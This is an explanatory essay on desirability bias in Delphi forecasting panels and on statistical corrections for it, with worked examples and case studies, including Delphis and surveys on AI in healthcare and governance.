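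Winkler and Moser discuss two biases that affect how panelists revise their forecasts. The bandwagon effect leads panelists to adopt a view because it is popular, while belief perseverance leads them to keep their first view despite good evidence against it. Organisers who press panelists to reconsider may weaken belief perseverance but strengthen the bandwagon effect. If nearly all panelists want the same outcome, the bandwagon effect would shift the forecasts of the few neutral members towards that outcome.

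### Who joins the panel

Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, reviewed research on group forecasts and concluded that a change of opinion is most likely to be appropriate when members differ from each other and the group protects minority opinion. For desirability bias, the members have to differ in what they want. Suppose a share $h$ of the panel wants a development, a share $f$ doesn't want it, and the rest are neutral. If a wish moves an answer by $s$ points in either direction, the error in the group mean is

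$$s(h - f)$$

If enthusiasm raises a member's forecast by 15 points and opposition lowers it by 15, a panel of 24 enthusiasts, 8 opponents and 8 neutral members will have an average forecast 6 points too high. Replacing eight enthusiastic developers with eight equally enthusiastic hospital managers makes the panel more professionally varied but leaves the error at 6 points. Replacing them with eight opponents reduces it to zero. This assumes that hopes and fears shift forecasts by the same amount. If enthusiasts add 15 points but opponents subtract only 5, a panel split evenly between them is still 5 points too high.

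People in different jobs can easily share the same hope. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) covers the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. The 22 people who replied, out of 46 invited, included researchers, clinicians, managers, engineers and funders, and 59 percent of them had been involved in the field for ten years or more. McKenzie and colleagues expect such people to be more optimistic than scientists in general, because people who believe in biostasis are more likely to join the field.

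Their answers were nonetheless quite cautious. Eight of the 22 were unsure when a major regulator would first approve a preservation procedure based on indirect evidence that it works, and two said this would never happen. Three expected approval by 2040 and seven expected it after 2060. A shared hope therefore doesn't guarantee an early forecast. Even these dates could be too early, but we can't tell without a comparison group that has similar knowledge and less attachment to the field.

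A panel can also share a policy goal. *The Health Equity and Effectiveness of Policy Options to Reduce Dietary Salt* used a panel of experts who all had an academic interest in promoting health through lower salt intake. The researchers acknowledged that other experts would probably have judged the policies differently. They collected each expert's forecast without group discussion, which keeps experts from following one another but cannot remove a preference they all share.

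Even a balanced list of invitations can produce an unbalanced panel. Suppose a team invites 50 people who want AI diagnosis and 50 who have no preference. If 60 percent of the enthusiasts reply but only 30 percent of the others, the panel will have 30 enthusiasts and 15 neutral members. If wanting the technology again shifts each enthusiast's forecast by 15 points, the average error rises from 7.5 points among those invited to 10 points among those who reply. Steinmüller lists incentives that appeal only to certain experts as one way to bias a panel deliberately, but an organiser could also choose one by accident.

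People may also join a panel out of fear. A survey about whether AI will replace radiologists may attract the radiologists who worry about it most. Since fear can lower or raise an estimate, an organiser cannot assume that a worried panel will balance a hopeful one.

Convenient recruitment tends to add people who think alike. Beiderbeck and colleagues recruited experts from their own network for preliminary interviews, which saved time and brought a 71 percent response rate. They also asked those experts to suggest others for the main survey, but they warn that a close network may be biased and like-minded. The main survey included questions about optimism and current mood. The answers can help an analyst notice afterwards that a panel was unusually hopeful or gloomy, but they don't change who is on it.

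Adding opponents to balance a panel's wishes makes the forecast worse if the enthusiasts' 55 percent rests on good trial results that the opponents haven't read. Tichy's most optimistic panelists also rated their own knowledge highest, so an organiser who replaced them might remove a bias, lose useful knowledge, or both. Recruiting people who know the evidence equally well but have opposing stakes avoids this problem. For AI diagnosis, a team might pair the engineers who build the systems with radiologists who have tested them and fear for their jobs.

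Bolger and colleagues tested the effect of diversity in arguments. Some participants read the same reason repeatedly for each side, while others read three different reasons for each side. This had no detectable effect on accuracy. Because the study didn't vary the wishes behind the arguments, it isn't evidence for or against the advice to recruit people with opposing wishes.

### Concrete and abstract wording

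The most extensive evidence on question design comes from Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the question formulation in Delphi-like surveys*. They analysed 32,000 observations from 33 Delphis, which involved almost 2,000 experts from more than 50 countries, according to the German business school Steinbeis-SIBE. They used a method from linguistics to measure how abstract each question was, and found that answers to abstract or long questions tended to be less extreme and to vary less between panelists.

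Answers can become less extreme without becoming less biased. Suppose enthusiasts give a clearly worded projection a 70 percent probability and opponents give it 30 percent. If vague wording pulls everyone a quarter of the way towards 50, the answers become 65 and 35 percent, and the gap falls from 40 points to 30. An analyst might conclude that vague wording had reduced wishful thinking, when it had only made panelists less willing to commit themselves. Vague wording may also make a panel look closer to consensus than it is.

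Vague question wording could also increase desirability bias, because enthusiasts can choose a reading that is easy to fulfil, while opponents can choose one that is hard to fulfil.

Markmann and colleagues' results don't show which effect is larger, because they cover the clarity and spread of answers but not the link with desirability. The questions also came from surveys on different subjects. If the abstract ones were more often about distant or unfamiliar developments, that may partly explain why panelists answered them cautiously. A team could isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning half of a panel a concrete version of each projection and the other half an abstract version.

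Organisers can make a question less ambiguous by adding definitions, but each one makes the question longer, and long questions affected answers in a similar way to abstract questions. Letting panelists open a definition if they need it might help, though some will not open it and will interpret the question differently from the rest of the panel.

### Arguments for both sides

Beiderbeck and colleagues showed opposing arguments with each projection, partly to guard against desirability bias. They also provided separate spaces for comments on why the projection might or might not come true. An enthusiast who would normally think only of reasons in favour, such as staff shortages, therefore had to read about obstacles too and was prompted to name some.

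This should help with wishful thinking that comes from a one-sided search for evidence. It should help less with wishful thinking that comes from weighing evidence unevenly, since an enthusiast can still read opposing arguments more critically than supporting ones. She may also leave the box for opposing comments empty, or fill it with an objection she finds easy to dismiss.

The choice of arguments can itself introduce bias. For example, two strong arguments for AI diagnosis and two weak ones against it are balanced only in number. If everyone on the research team wants the technology, they may not notice that the opposing arguments are weak. They could ask an opponent of the technology to write those arguments, then have people outside the panel rate how persuasive each argument is.

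Beiderbeck and colleagues showed the arguments to all their panelists, so their study has no comparison panel that saw none. Presenting balanced arguments is a reasonable precaution, but its effect on desirability bias is unknown. If balanced arguments work the same way as longer questions, they might make answers less extreme without making them more accurate.

### Warnings and briefings

Organisers can also tell panelists about the bias. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends identifying the biases a given group of experts is likely to have and explaining them during training. It also suggests asking experts for their plausible upper and lower limits first, and giving them a chance to revise. It notes that existing guidelines contain very little on how to minimise bias.

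The first interview with each expert in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* included a brief discussion of several biases, among them motivational bias, the distortion that comes from having a stake in the answer. The study did not compare these experts with others who had no such discussion, so we cannot tell from the forecasts whether it helped.

A warning about desirability bias works only if the biased panelists act on it. Suppose the correct probability for a projection about AI diagnosis is 40 percent, and some panelists who called it desirable respond to the warning by subtracting 10 points. An enthusiast who was at 55 percent comes down to 45, which is closer to correct. A colleague who also likes AI diagnosis, but had judged the evidence fairly, goes from 40 to 30. Panelists who feel certain they are objective change nothing. The average may improve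 or worsen depending on how many people are in each group.

Organisers can brief forecasters on the policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology's future cost and performance, without asking them to diagnose their own bias. In a pilot experiment, forecasters who received such briefings gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This is encouraging because experts' ranges for future technologies are often too narrow.

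But a panelist can widen her range without changing her optimistic estimate. If she expects AI diagnosis in 2034 and extends her range from 2032–2036 to 2029–2039, she has become less certain but no less optimistic. To reduce desirability bias, the briefing would also have to move her central date later, for example by making her think about hospital budgets and liability law, and the result on ranges doesn't show that it would.

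### Testing a preventive measure

Winkler and Moser propose adapting a Delphi's design to the biases it is likely to face. Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni (2020), in *Expert biases in technology foresight*, also discuss how to mitigate biases, including desirability bias and the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views. Such recommendations have a basis in psychology but may do little in a real panel. Bolger and colleagues point out that much common advice on Delphi, including on the number of rounds, the type of feedback and the variety of panelists, comes from practitioners and lacks laboratory evidence.

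A team could test whether balanced arguments reduce the bias by showing them to a random half of its panel. If the arguments work, the gap between enthusiasts and opponents in a divided panel should be smaller in that half. In a united panel, that half should give a lower mean estimate for the projections everyone wants.

Small panels make it difficult to detect whether balanced arguments narrow the gap between enthusiasts' and opponents' average forecasts. Suppose each half of the panel has ten enthusiasts and ten opponents, and answers within each camp have a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference in this gap between the two halves then has a standard error of about 13 points. If balanced arguments cut the gap from 10 points to 5, the team could not detect the change from a single projection. With 40 projections, the standard error would fall to about 2 points if errors were unrelated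 across projections, and the team would have a good chance of detecting the change.

Bolger and colleagues' method allows such tests to be run with fewer participants. They calculate that an experiment comparing ordinary Delphi groups of five and nine people would need 840 participants, because each group counts as only one observation. If participants instead respond individually to answers that the researchers collected beforehand, the experiment would need only 120, plus up to about 60 to supply those answers.

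Researchers could use the same method to make participants want a particular outcome. They could promise a random half of the participants a small prize if a forecast event happens and the other half a prize if it doesn't, then vary whether participants read answers from people with the same stake or the opposite one. The difference between the two groups' forecasts after each kind of feedback would show how much of the desire's effect remained.

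## Asking about desirability separately and correcting the forecast

Even if an organiser can't prevent desirability bias, an analyst can estimate it when panellists rate desirability and probability separately. She can use the two ratings to work out roughly what the panel would have forecast if its members had no preference about the outcome, then publish this adjusted forecast next to the original. This is a post-hoc correction, because she makes it after the survey has closed.

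### How desirability became a separate question

Gordon and Helmer's automation panel rated the desirability of ten policies in 1964, but the policy Delphi made such ratings routine. Murray Turoff, an analyst at the US Office of Emergency Preparedness, introduced the policy Delphi in 1969. Linstone and Turoff (1975) explain in *The Delphi Method* that earlier Delphis mostly sought agreement among experts on technical subjects. Turoff wanted the strongest opposing views on a policy, so that a decision-maker could see every option and the arguments for it.

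Panelists in a policy Delphi rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and confidence. Turoff defined four levels of desirability. A "very desirable" option is extremely beneficial and justifiable on its own merit, while a "desirable" one is beneficial but justifiable only alongside other measures. An "undesirable" option is harmful and acceptable only as a by-product of something very desirable, and a "very undesirable" one is never justifiable.

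Turoff left out a neutral answer, although panelists could always choose "no judgment". He argued that a neutral position adds little to a policy debate and that people think harder when they have to take a side. Leaving it out makes sense in a debate, but it hinders an analyst who wants to correct a forecast, because she needs to know what neutral panelists expect.

Technology Delphis usually ask about probability instead of feasibility. A law requiring a doctor to confirm every AI diagnosis might be feasible but improbable, because no government plans to pass it.

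The desirability question also varies between surveys. Beiderbeck and colleagues used five points from "very low" to "very high". *Options for making responsive future strategy to foster sustainability transitions* (Mangelkramer, 2024) reports a Delphi on German farming and food that used five points from "absolutely not desirable" to "absolutely desirable", with the middle one labelled "neutral". Turoff defines desirability by an option's benefits and harms, whereas Mangelkramer describes it as whether experts want a future to happen. A radiologist who thinks AI diagnosis would be good for patients but bad for her career might answer 4 to one version and 2 to the other. Either view could influence her forecast, so a team with room for two questions could ask about both.

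The order of the questions may matter too. A panelist who has just recorded her hope for AI diagnosis may find it easier to keep that hope out of her forecast, or she may have it more firmly in mind. A team could find out by asking a random half of the panel about desirability first and the other half about probability first.

### The cost of a longer survey

Turoff advised against asking panelists to rate an item on more than two scales. Beiderbeck and colleagues used four for each of their 15 statements, or 60 ratings in total. They also provided three comment boxes per statement, but none for desirability, to save time. Participants needed about 45 minutes, which the team considered the upper limit for its field. Written reasons would have helped readers interpret the desirability ratings, since a panelist might want AI diagnosis because the trials look good or because their company sells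 the systems.

Some teams don't ask about desirability. For *A look into the future of blockchain technology* (2021), Levis, Fontana and Ughetto asked experts about the probability and impact of 20 projections for blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, in Europe by 2030. They left out desirability to make the questionnaire faster and reduce dropout. Of the 50 experts they invited, 35 answered the first round and 28 the second. No comparison group received the longer version, so we can't tell how many dropouts the shorter one prevented.

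Levis and colleagues recruited experts who worked on blockchain projects, and the panel gave 12 of the 20 projections a final median probability of 75 percent. One of these projections was that most transactions in the European Union, including payments and property exchanges, would run on blockchain systems by 2030. The experts may have had good reasons for their estimates, but because the study didn't collect desirability ratings, an analyst can't check whether the experts who most wanted these outcomes gave the highest estimates.

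Vicente Oliva (2026) reviewed 164 policy Delphi studies in *The art in policy Delphi practice* and warns that long questionnaires can reduce response rates from round to round. A team could shorten the questionnaire by asking each panelist about the desirability of only a random half of the projections. It could also ask about desirability only in the first round, as Levis and colleagues did with impact, but it could not then see whether panelists' wishes changed.

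### Wanted but unlikely, likely but unwanted

Rating desirability separately is useful even if nobody corrects the forecast, because it shows where the future people expect differs from the one they want. Lintonen and colleagues published Finnish drug experts' ratings of likelihood and desirability side by side, and the answers include all four combinations of likely or unlikely with desirable or undesirable.

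| | Experts thought it likely | Experts thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts wanted it** | Courts can replace a prison sentence with treatment | Faster bans greatly reduce the supply of designer drugs |
| **Experts did not want it** | New synthetic drugs become much more common | Drugs and medicines partly replace alcohol |

A ministry can learn most from the top right and bottom left. The experts wanted fewer designer drugs but doubted that faster bans would achieve this, so a ministry that shares their aim should consider other measures. It should also prepare for more synthetic drugs, whether or not the panel wants them.

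Mangelkramer built a Delphi study around developments whose desirability and probability ratings conflict. She argues that foresight studies tend to neglect these because they give decision-makers the developments that experts agree are most desirable or most probable. She treats a wanted but improbable development as a missed opportunity and an unwanted but probable one as a threat.

Mangelkramer's 21 experts came from the German agri-food sector, and some belonged to the research projects that led to the survey. Over two rounds, they rated 15 statements about innovation for desirability, timing and the risks to six aspects of sustainability, such as social equality. The statements came from European Commission foresight studies. Mangelkramer then chose three statements with a gap between desirability and probability. In a third round, she asked the experts who had completed the first two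 to explain these gaps and suggest responses. She concludes that this round identified specific actions that could steer research and innovation away from unsustainable paths.

Desirability bias can hide some of these gaps between what a panel wants and what it expects. Suppose the evidence gives a wanted technology a 45 percent chance, but wishful thinking leads the panel to say 55. An analyst who divides likely from unlikely at 50 percent will file it under "wanted and likely", and nobody will ask what is holding it back. The bias can't explain why a panel rates a wanted development as unlikely, because it would have raised that rating. A gap that appears on a map of desirability and likelihood is therefore more trustworthy than the absence of one.

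### A correction for one projection

Ecken and colleagues propose a post-hoc procedure that identifies desirability bias in a Delphi's results, estimates its size, and adjusts the expected probabilities according to panelists' desirability ratings. They intend the adjusted figures to complement the usual results, so that decision-makers can see when, and by how much, a forecast may be biased.

A straight-line regression for a single projection shows the principle. If $P$ is a panelist's expected probability, $D$ is her desirability rating and 3 means neutral, the line is

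$$P = a + b(D - 3)$$

The slope $b$ is the number of percentage points that go with one extra step of desirability. The intercept $a$ is the line's estimate for a neutral panelist. To correct an answer, the analyst subtracts the part that goes with the panelist's wish:

$$P_{\text{corrected}} = P - b(D - 3)$$

Suppose five people judge the projection about AI diagnosis. Two are neutral (3), one likes the idea (4) and two like it very much (5). The best-fitting line has a slope of 10, so the analyst subtracts 10 points from the answer of the panelist who chose 4 and 20 points from each answer of the two who chose 5.

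| Panelist | Desirability | Probability | Corrected to neutral (3) | Adjusted to panel average (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| B | 3 | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| C | 4 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| D | 5 | 65% | 45% | 55% |
| E | 5 | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| **Mean** | **4** | **60%** | **50%** | **60%** |

The correction lowers the mean forecast from 60 to 50 percent. For an unwelcome development, most desirability ratings would be below 3, and the same formula would raise the mean forecast. With so few panelists, the slope is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 19, so the adjustment to this panel's mean could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points.

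The last column of the table shows the result of adjusting every answer to the panel's average desirability by subtracting $b(D - 4)$. This lowers the enthusiasts' answers by 10 points and raises the neutral panelists' answers by 10, so the mean stays at 60. Researchers who say they have "controlled for" desirability have often done something equivalent. The adjustment removes differences between panelists that go with their wishes, but leaves the effect of the panel's average desirability in the forecast. To remove that effect, the analyst needs a neutral point that isn't based on the panel's average.

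A corrected forecast can also supplement an analysis of disagreement. Warth, von der Gracht and Darkow (2013), in *A dissent-based approach for multi-stakeholder scenario development*, surveyed 140 experts from 15 stakeholder groups about electric vehicles in 2030. To understand why the experts disagreed, they examined differences between stakeholder groups, then desirability bias, outliers, opposing camps and clusters of experts with similar answers. These explanations can overlap. For example, if carmakers want electric vehicles more than oil companies do, the difference between their forecasts may largely disappear once the analyst corrects for desirability. Warth and colleagues used their analysis to write seven partly conflicting scenarios instead of one forecast.

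### What correlations can detect

Beiderbeck and colleagues suggest calculating a simple correlation between desirability and probability, or "partializing out" the influence of desirability on probability, as quicker alternatives to Ecken and colleagues' adjustment.

In the five-person panel, the simple correlation of 0.89 shows that the keener panelists gave higher estimates, but not how much higher. If the five answers had been 57, 59, 60, 61 and 63 percent, the correlation would still be 0.89, but the slope would be 2 and the correction would lower the mean by only 2 points. A team that reports only correlations could therefore alarm readers about a trivial difference.

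Partialling out desirability helps explain differences between groups of panelists. Suppose D and E are software developers and the other three are doctors. The developers' answers average 70 percent and the doctors' about 53, and the correlation between being a developer and giving a high probability is 0.82. The partial correlation, which controls for desirability, is exactly zero. In this example, the developers' greater enthusiasm statistically accounts for all of the difference between the two groups' average forecasts. But the ministry can't use the partial correlation to decide whether to plan for 60 percent or 50.

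Neither method uses a neutral point, so neither can correct a shared bias. For one projection, however, the full correction takes little extra work, because the analyst can calculate the slope from the correlation and the two standard deviations:

$$b = r\,\frac{s_P}{s_D}$$

Here $r$ is 0.89, $s_P$ is 11.2 points and $s_D$ is 1 step, which again gives a slope of 10. If a published Delphi includes these figures and the two means for each projection, readers can calculate the correction. An analyst needs to rearrange the data into one row per answer only when combining projections.

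### Which round to correct

Feedback makes the neutral panelists less useful as a benchmark. Those who move towards the group average take on some of the enthusiasts' bias.

Suppose all five panelists see the mean of 60 percent and move a third of the way towards it. Their new answers are 50, 57, 60, 63 and 70 percent. The slope falls from 10 to 6.7, and the same correction now gives a mean of about 53 percent instead of 50.

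An analyst can avoid this by estimating the slope from first-round answers, which panelists gave before they saw anyone else's. But the second round may have added useful facts that belong in the final forecast. One compromise is to subtract the first-round adjustment, here 10 points, from the final mean. This works if feedback did not change the shared bias, as in the example. If enthusiasts had already lowered their forecasts after reading the panelists' written reasons, the analyst would be subtracting the same bias twice.

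### Correcting a forecast date

The same approach works when panelists give a year, but the slope should be negative, because people who want a development tend to expect it sooner. Suppose the five panelists, in the same order, expect AI diagnosis in 2042, 2038, 2037, 2036 and 2032. The average is 2037 and the slope is −3, so each additional step of desirability goes with a date three years earlier. The corrected years are 2042, 2038, 2040, 2042 and 2038, and their average is 2040.

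A fixed number of years per step can give absurd results for developments that are close. Take a panelist who strongly dislikes a technology, with a rating of 1, but expects it within two years. The correction moves her date six years earlier, into the past. An analyst can prevent this by assuming that a wish changes the wait by a percentage. If $T$ is the number of years from the survey to the expected arrival, she fits

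$$\ln T = a + b(D - 3)$$

and multiplies each wait by $e^{-b(D-3)}$. With a slope of −0.2, a panelist who rates desirability at 5 and expects a wait of 10 years gets a corrected wait of 15, while a wait of 30 years becomes 45. Under the first method, both would have gained six years. The choice between them matters most for distant technologies, for which there is least evidence to decide it.

Panelists who answer "never" are harder to handle. If they mostly dislike the technology, dropping them removes the strongest evidence that opponents expect it later, so the estimated slope is too small. Mangelkramer's experts chose from four eleven-year periods, starting with 2022–2032 and ending with 2055–2065, or "never", and she numbered these options from 1 to 5. Fitting a straight line to these numbers treats the step from the last period to "never" as equal to the step from one period to the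 next. Ordinal regression suits such answers better because it uses only their order. It estimates how much more likely a keen panelist is to choose an earlier option.

Beiderbeck and colleagues mention another format, in which panelists give a probability for each of several dates. An analyst can correct each probability as an ordinary percentage, but has to check that the results are consistent. Suppose a panel with an average desirability of 4 gives a technology a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 55 percent chance by 2040. If the slopes for the two dates are 5 and 12, the corrected figures are 45 and 43 percent, which is impossible because anything that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. Using one slope for both dates would remove the contradiction, but would also hide any tendency for desirability to bias forecasts more for later dates.

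### Panels that agree about what they want

If every panelist gives the same desirability rating, whether out of shared hope or shared dread, the slope doesn't exist.

Near-agreement on desirability is almost as bad as full agreement. Suppose answers scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a panel of 40 with an average desirability of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the adjustment to the mean has a standard error of 1.3 points. In an equally large panel with an average of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 10 points, because the analyst knows less about the slope and has to extend the line further to reach neutral. The second panel needs a correction more than the first, but an estimated adjustment of 10 points would be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

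She can get around this by borrowing a slope from projections on which the panel's wishes differ. If one step of desirability is associated with an average of 5 points across the other projections, she would lower a unanimous panel's forecast for AI diagnosis from 55 to 45 percent. This approach could plausibly work for the mobile-work Delphi. Almost everyone gave webcam monitoring the lowest desirability rating, but ratings varied a good deal across all scenarios. Kauffeld and colleagues report an average of −0.04, on a scale where 0 is neutral, and a standard deviation of 1.45. An assumed slope of 3 points per step would raise the 2030 forecast for monitoring from 27 to about 36 percent.

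This correction assumes that wishes have the same effect on every projection. The laboratory experiments suggest that wishes have more effect when evidence is scarce, so a slope estimated from familiar technologies may be too small for an untried one.

### Straight lines and neutral points

A linear correction can produce impossible probabilities. With a slope of 10 percentage points per step of desirability, a 15 percent forecast from a panelist who rates desirability at 5 becomes −5 percent. An analyst can avoid this by working with odds. If each step of desirability multiplies the odds by 1.5, the analyst divides this panelist's odds by 1.5 twice, or by 2.25 in total, which turns 15 percent into 7. The same correction turns a 55 percent forecast into 35.

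A linear correction is also inaccurate if hopes and fears have unequal effects. Suppose neutral panelists correctly say 40 percent, strong enthusiasts say 55 and strong opponents say 35, and the three groups are the same size. The mean is 43.3 percent, which is too high, but the linear correction does not change it because the average desirability is 3, the neutral score. Fitting separate slopes above and below neutral would solve this if enough people on each side answer.

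A neutral rating is hard to interpret. A panelist may choose 3 because she doesn't care, because she sees large benefits and equally large harms, or because she has never thought about it. Stocké and Hunkler (2007), in *Measures of desirability beliefs and their validity as indicators*, discuss a similar problem in research on people who answer surveys to look good. The usual measure there, a single rating of how desirable an answer seems, is valid only under certain assumptions, including one about neutrality.

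The choice of neutral point changes the corrected forecast. Suppose the five panelists are polite about new technology, and someone with no real preference would choose 3.5 on average. The corrected mean is then 55 percent, not 50. Beiderbeck and colleagues' scale is even more ambiguous because "very low" desirability could mean either indifference or strong dislike. If indifferent people chose 1 on such a scale, the corrected mean in the example would be 30 percent. A middle answer such as "I would not mind either way" would reduce the ambiguity. On Turoff's four-step scale, the analyst would have to place neutral somewhere between "desirable" and "undesirable", with no neutral answers to check the estimate against.

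Careless and dishonest ratings weaken the correction too. If panelists choose between desirability ratings of 3 and 4 almost at random, the noise flattens the line and makes the correction too small. A developer who wants to attract funding can enter 80 percent for AI diagnosis and claim to be neutral about it. The analyst will then leave that forecast uncorrected and treat it as a benchmark for everyone else's. Such false ratings are more likely if panelists know how the team will use them.

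### Knowledge that the correction removes

The slope measures the whole link between desirability and probability, including any part that comes from knowledge or from people's efforts to bring about what they want. Suppose D and E are keen on AI diagnosis because they have read excellent trial results that A and B haven't seen. The correction then lowers each of their answers by 20 points, even though the evidence justified the higher figures. If the true chance is 60 percent, the correction lowers an accurate forecast to 50 percent.

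If an analyst believes that a share $k$ of the slope comes from wishful thinking, she can correct only that share. The panel's mean $\bar{P}$ becomes

$$\bar{P} - kb(\bar{D} - 3)$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average desirability. In the five-person panel, the result is 60 percent if none of the link is wishful thinking, 55 if half of it is and 50 if all of it is. The desirability ratings can't reveal $k$, so a careful analyst would report this range and explain which part she finds plausible. The range has no fixed lower end if panelists also underrate what they want, for example because they are bracing for disappointment. A wish could then have a stronger effect than the slope suggests.

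Information about the panelists can narrow the range. If forecasts from panelists who have read the same trials still vary with their wishes, a high $k$ becomes more plausible. The analyst can also control for knowledge in the regression and use only the remaining slope for desirability. A short checklist of trials and purchasing plans that panelists have seen would measure knowledge better than self-ratings.

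Correcting a forecast is harder when people who want a development can help bring it about. If the panel's enthusiasm for AI diagnosis matches that of the hospital managers who decide what to buy, removing its effect from the forecast also removes a sign that hospitals will adopt the technology. The case for a full correction is therefore stronger when neither the panelists nor people like them can do much to influence the development.

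### Whether corrected forecasts are more accurate

None of these studies shows that corrected forecasts are more accurate. Beiderbeck and colleagues published their methods in 2021, before anyone could check their projections for 2022.

Reviewers could now score some of those projections. One was that investors would hold more shares in European football clubs in 2022 because of COVID-19. Reviewers could check share registers to see whether investors' holdings had grown, but they would also have to decide whether the pandemic was the reason.

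The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AI diagnosis arrives on time, the original forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 and the corrected 50 percent scores 0.25. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.25. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of which forecast was better. On average, the correction improves the score if the true chance is below 55 percent, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

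A convincing test would need many projections. Suppose the original forecasts are all 60 percent, the corrected ones are all 50 percent and the true chance is 50 percent. The expected improvement in the Brier score is 0.01, while the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across projections. It would take around 400 independent projections for the improvement to reach twice its standard error. No single Delphi is that large, so researchers would have to pool projections whose dates have passed from many surveys that asked about desirability.

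Tests of the correction would also need to include unwanted developments. If a panel overestimates every kind of change, lowering its forecasts for wanted developments will make them more accurate, even if desire had nothing to do with the error. The same correction raises the panel's forecasts for unwanted developments, which would make those less accurate. Lowering every forecast by the same amount, without asking about desirability, would then work better.

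## Forecasts of AI benefits and arrival dates

An analyst can correct a forecast for desirability only if the panel rated both desirability and probability. Few Delphis about AI publish both ratings. The best-known AI forecasts come from ordinary surveys, in which people answer once without seeing others' answers, or from forecasting tournaments, in which they compete to be accurate.

### AI Delphis with desirability ratings

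Most AI Delphis cover one field, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing. Very few deal with how to govern AI, according to *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), which cites a 2025 review of AI Delphis by Alon and colleagues. Desirability questions are not standard. *Brace for Impact* (2024) describes a three-round Delphi with 30 specialists on AI and geopolitics up to 2040. It forecasts a high probability that AI will cause unemployment of 40 to 50 percent. But it reports only probabilities and impacts, so readers can't check whether the specialists who most feared mass unemployment also thought it most likely.

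Ojanen and colleagues held a policy Delphi on European AI governance in 2024. In the first round, 22 experts rated eight statements from 1 to 5 for both probability and desirability.

| Statement (shortened) | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up in the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
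| The EU AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's success in AI | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Safety concerns severely restrict larger AI models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |
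| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies and talent away | 2.64 | 1.86 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the result a "desirability-probability gap" because the experts strongly wanted global governance and citizen participation but didn't expect them. The gap doesn't rule out wishful thinking, though it looks like the opposite. The experts rated the probability of global governance at 2.91, which would still be too hopeful if the evidence supported only 2.

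Across the eight statements, the correlation between the two average ratings is −0.41. Without the first statement, it is +0.59. Whether this panel seems to expect what it wants or what it doesn't want therefore depends on a single statement.

The last statement is the easiest to suspect of wishful thinking. The experts didn't want regulation to drive companies away, and they thought it fairly unlikely. Only two of the 22 worked in industry; the rest were policymakers, academics and staff of NGOs and think tanks. A panel of company founders might have given a higher probability, though their own wishes could also have biased their forecast. By contrast, the experts expected less restriction of larger models than they wanted, and Ojanen and colleagues report that events have so far proved them right.

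The second round did not ask the experts to revise these ratings, so it can't show whether feedback would have changed them.

### A real panel on AI in hospitals

*Forecasting the future of smart hospitals* (Jovy-Klein, Stead and colleagues, 2024) describes a real-time Delphi that resembles the invented hospital study. Its 39 German-speaking experts came from hospitals, research and health technology companies. They rated how probable a development was by a fixed year for eight of the 23 projections, and chose the year they expected the development for the other 15.

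Like the Finnish drug experts, this panel expected a great deal that it didn't want. Among the eight fixed-year projections, the experts gave the highest probability to the one they wanted least, growing staff shortages and longer waits by 2027, which they rated 4.33 out of 5 for probability and 1.33 for desirability. Across all eight, the correlation between average probability and average desirability is −0.35.

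Jovy-Klein and colleagues convert the 4.33 rating to 86.6 percent by dividing it by five. These percentages are not expected probabilities, since the same calculation would have given 20 percent if every expert had chosen the lowest answer, "very low".

AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment using several kinds of data is among the projections with an open date. Two thirds of the answers put it at 2032, and its average desirability was 4.51. If wishes brought dates forward, the experts should have expected the most desirable developments soonest. They didn't. Twelve of the open-date projections had a single most common year:

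| Most common year | Number of projections | Average desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 2032 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 2037 | 5 | 4.3 |

The projections differ in difficulty, however. The most desirable of the twelve was a common data standard connecting hospitals with the rest of the healthcare system, which the experts did not expect until 2037. They may want it so much because hospitals have failed to achieve it for so long.

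Comparing experts with each other avoids this problem. Jovy-Klein and colleagues sorted the panel into clusters of people with similar answers. One cluster of 14 people welcomed changes that could mean fewer conversations between doctors and patients, while 13 "traditionalists" found those changes less desirable. The first group expected patients to become competent with health data sooner than the traditionalists did, as desirability bias would predict. But it expected medicine tailored to men and women later, around 2037, compared with 2032 for the traditionalists. The clusters therefore don't show a consistent link between wanting change and expecting it early.

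### Hope and a stake in the benefits

Some benefits of AI appeal to almost everyone. When the AI developer Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 48 percent ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. A panel asked whether AI will cure a major disease by 2040 would probably share this hope. Nearly all its members would choose the highest desirability rating, leaving too few neutral answers to correct for desirability bias.

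People who work in AI have further reasons to expect large benefits. Their income may depend on the technology's success, and they may like to think their work will matter. Many joined the field because they expected a lot from it. In an interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" gap between optimistic AI experts and a wary American public.

Anthropic found a similar gap between its staff and the public in an ordinary survey in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of these staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

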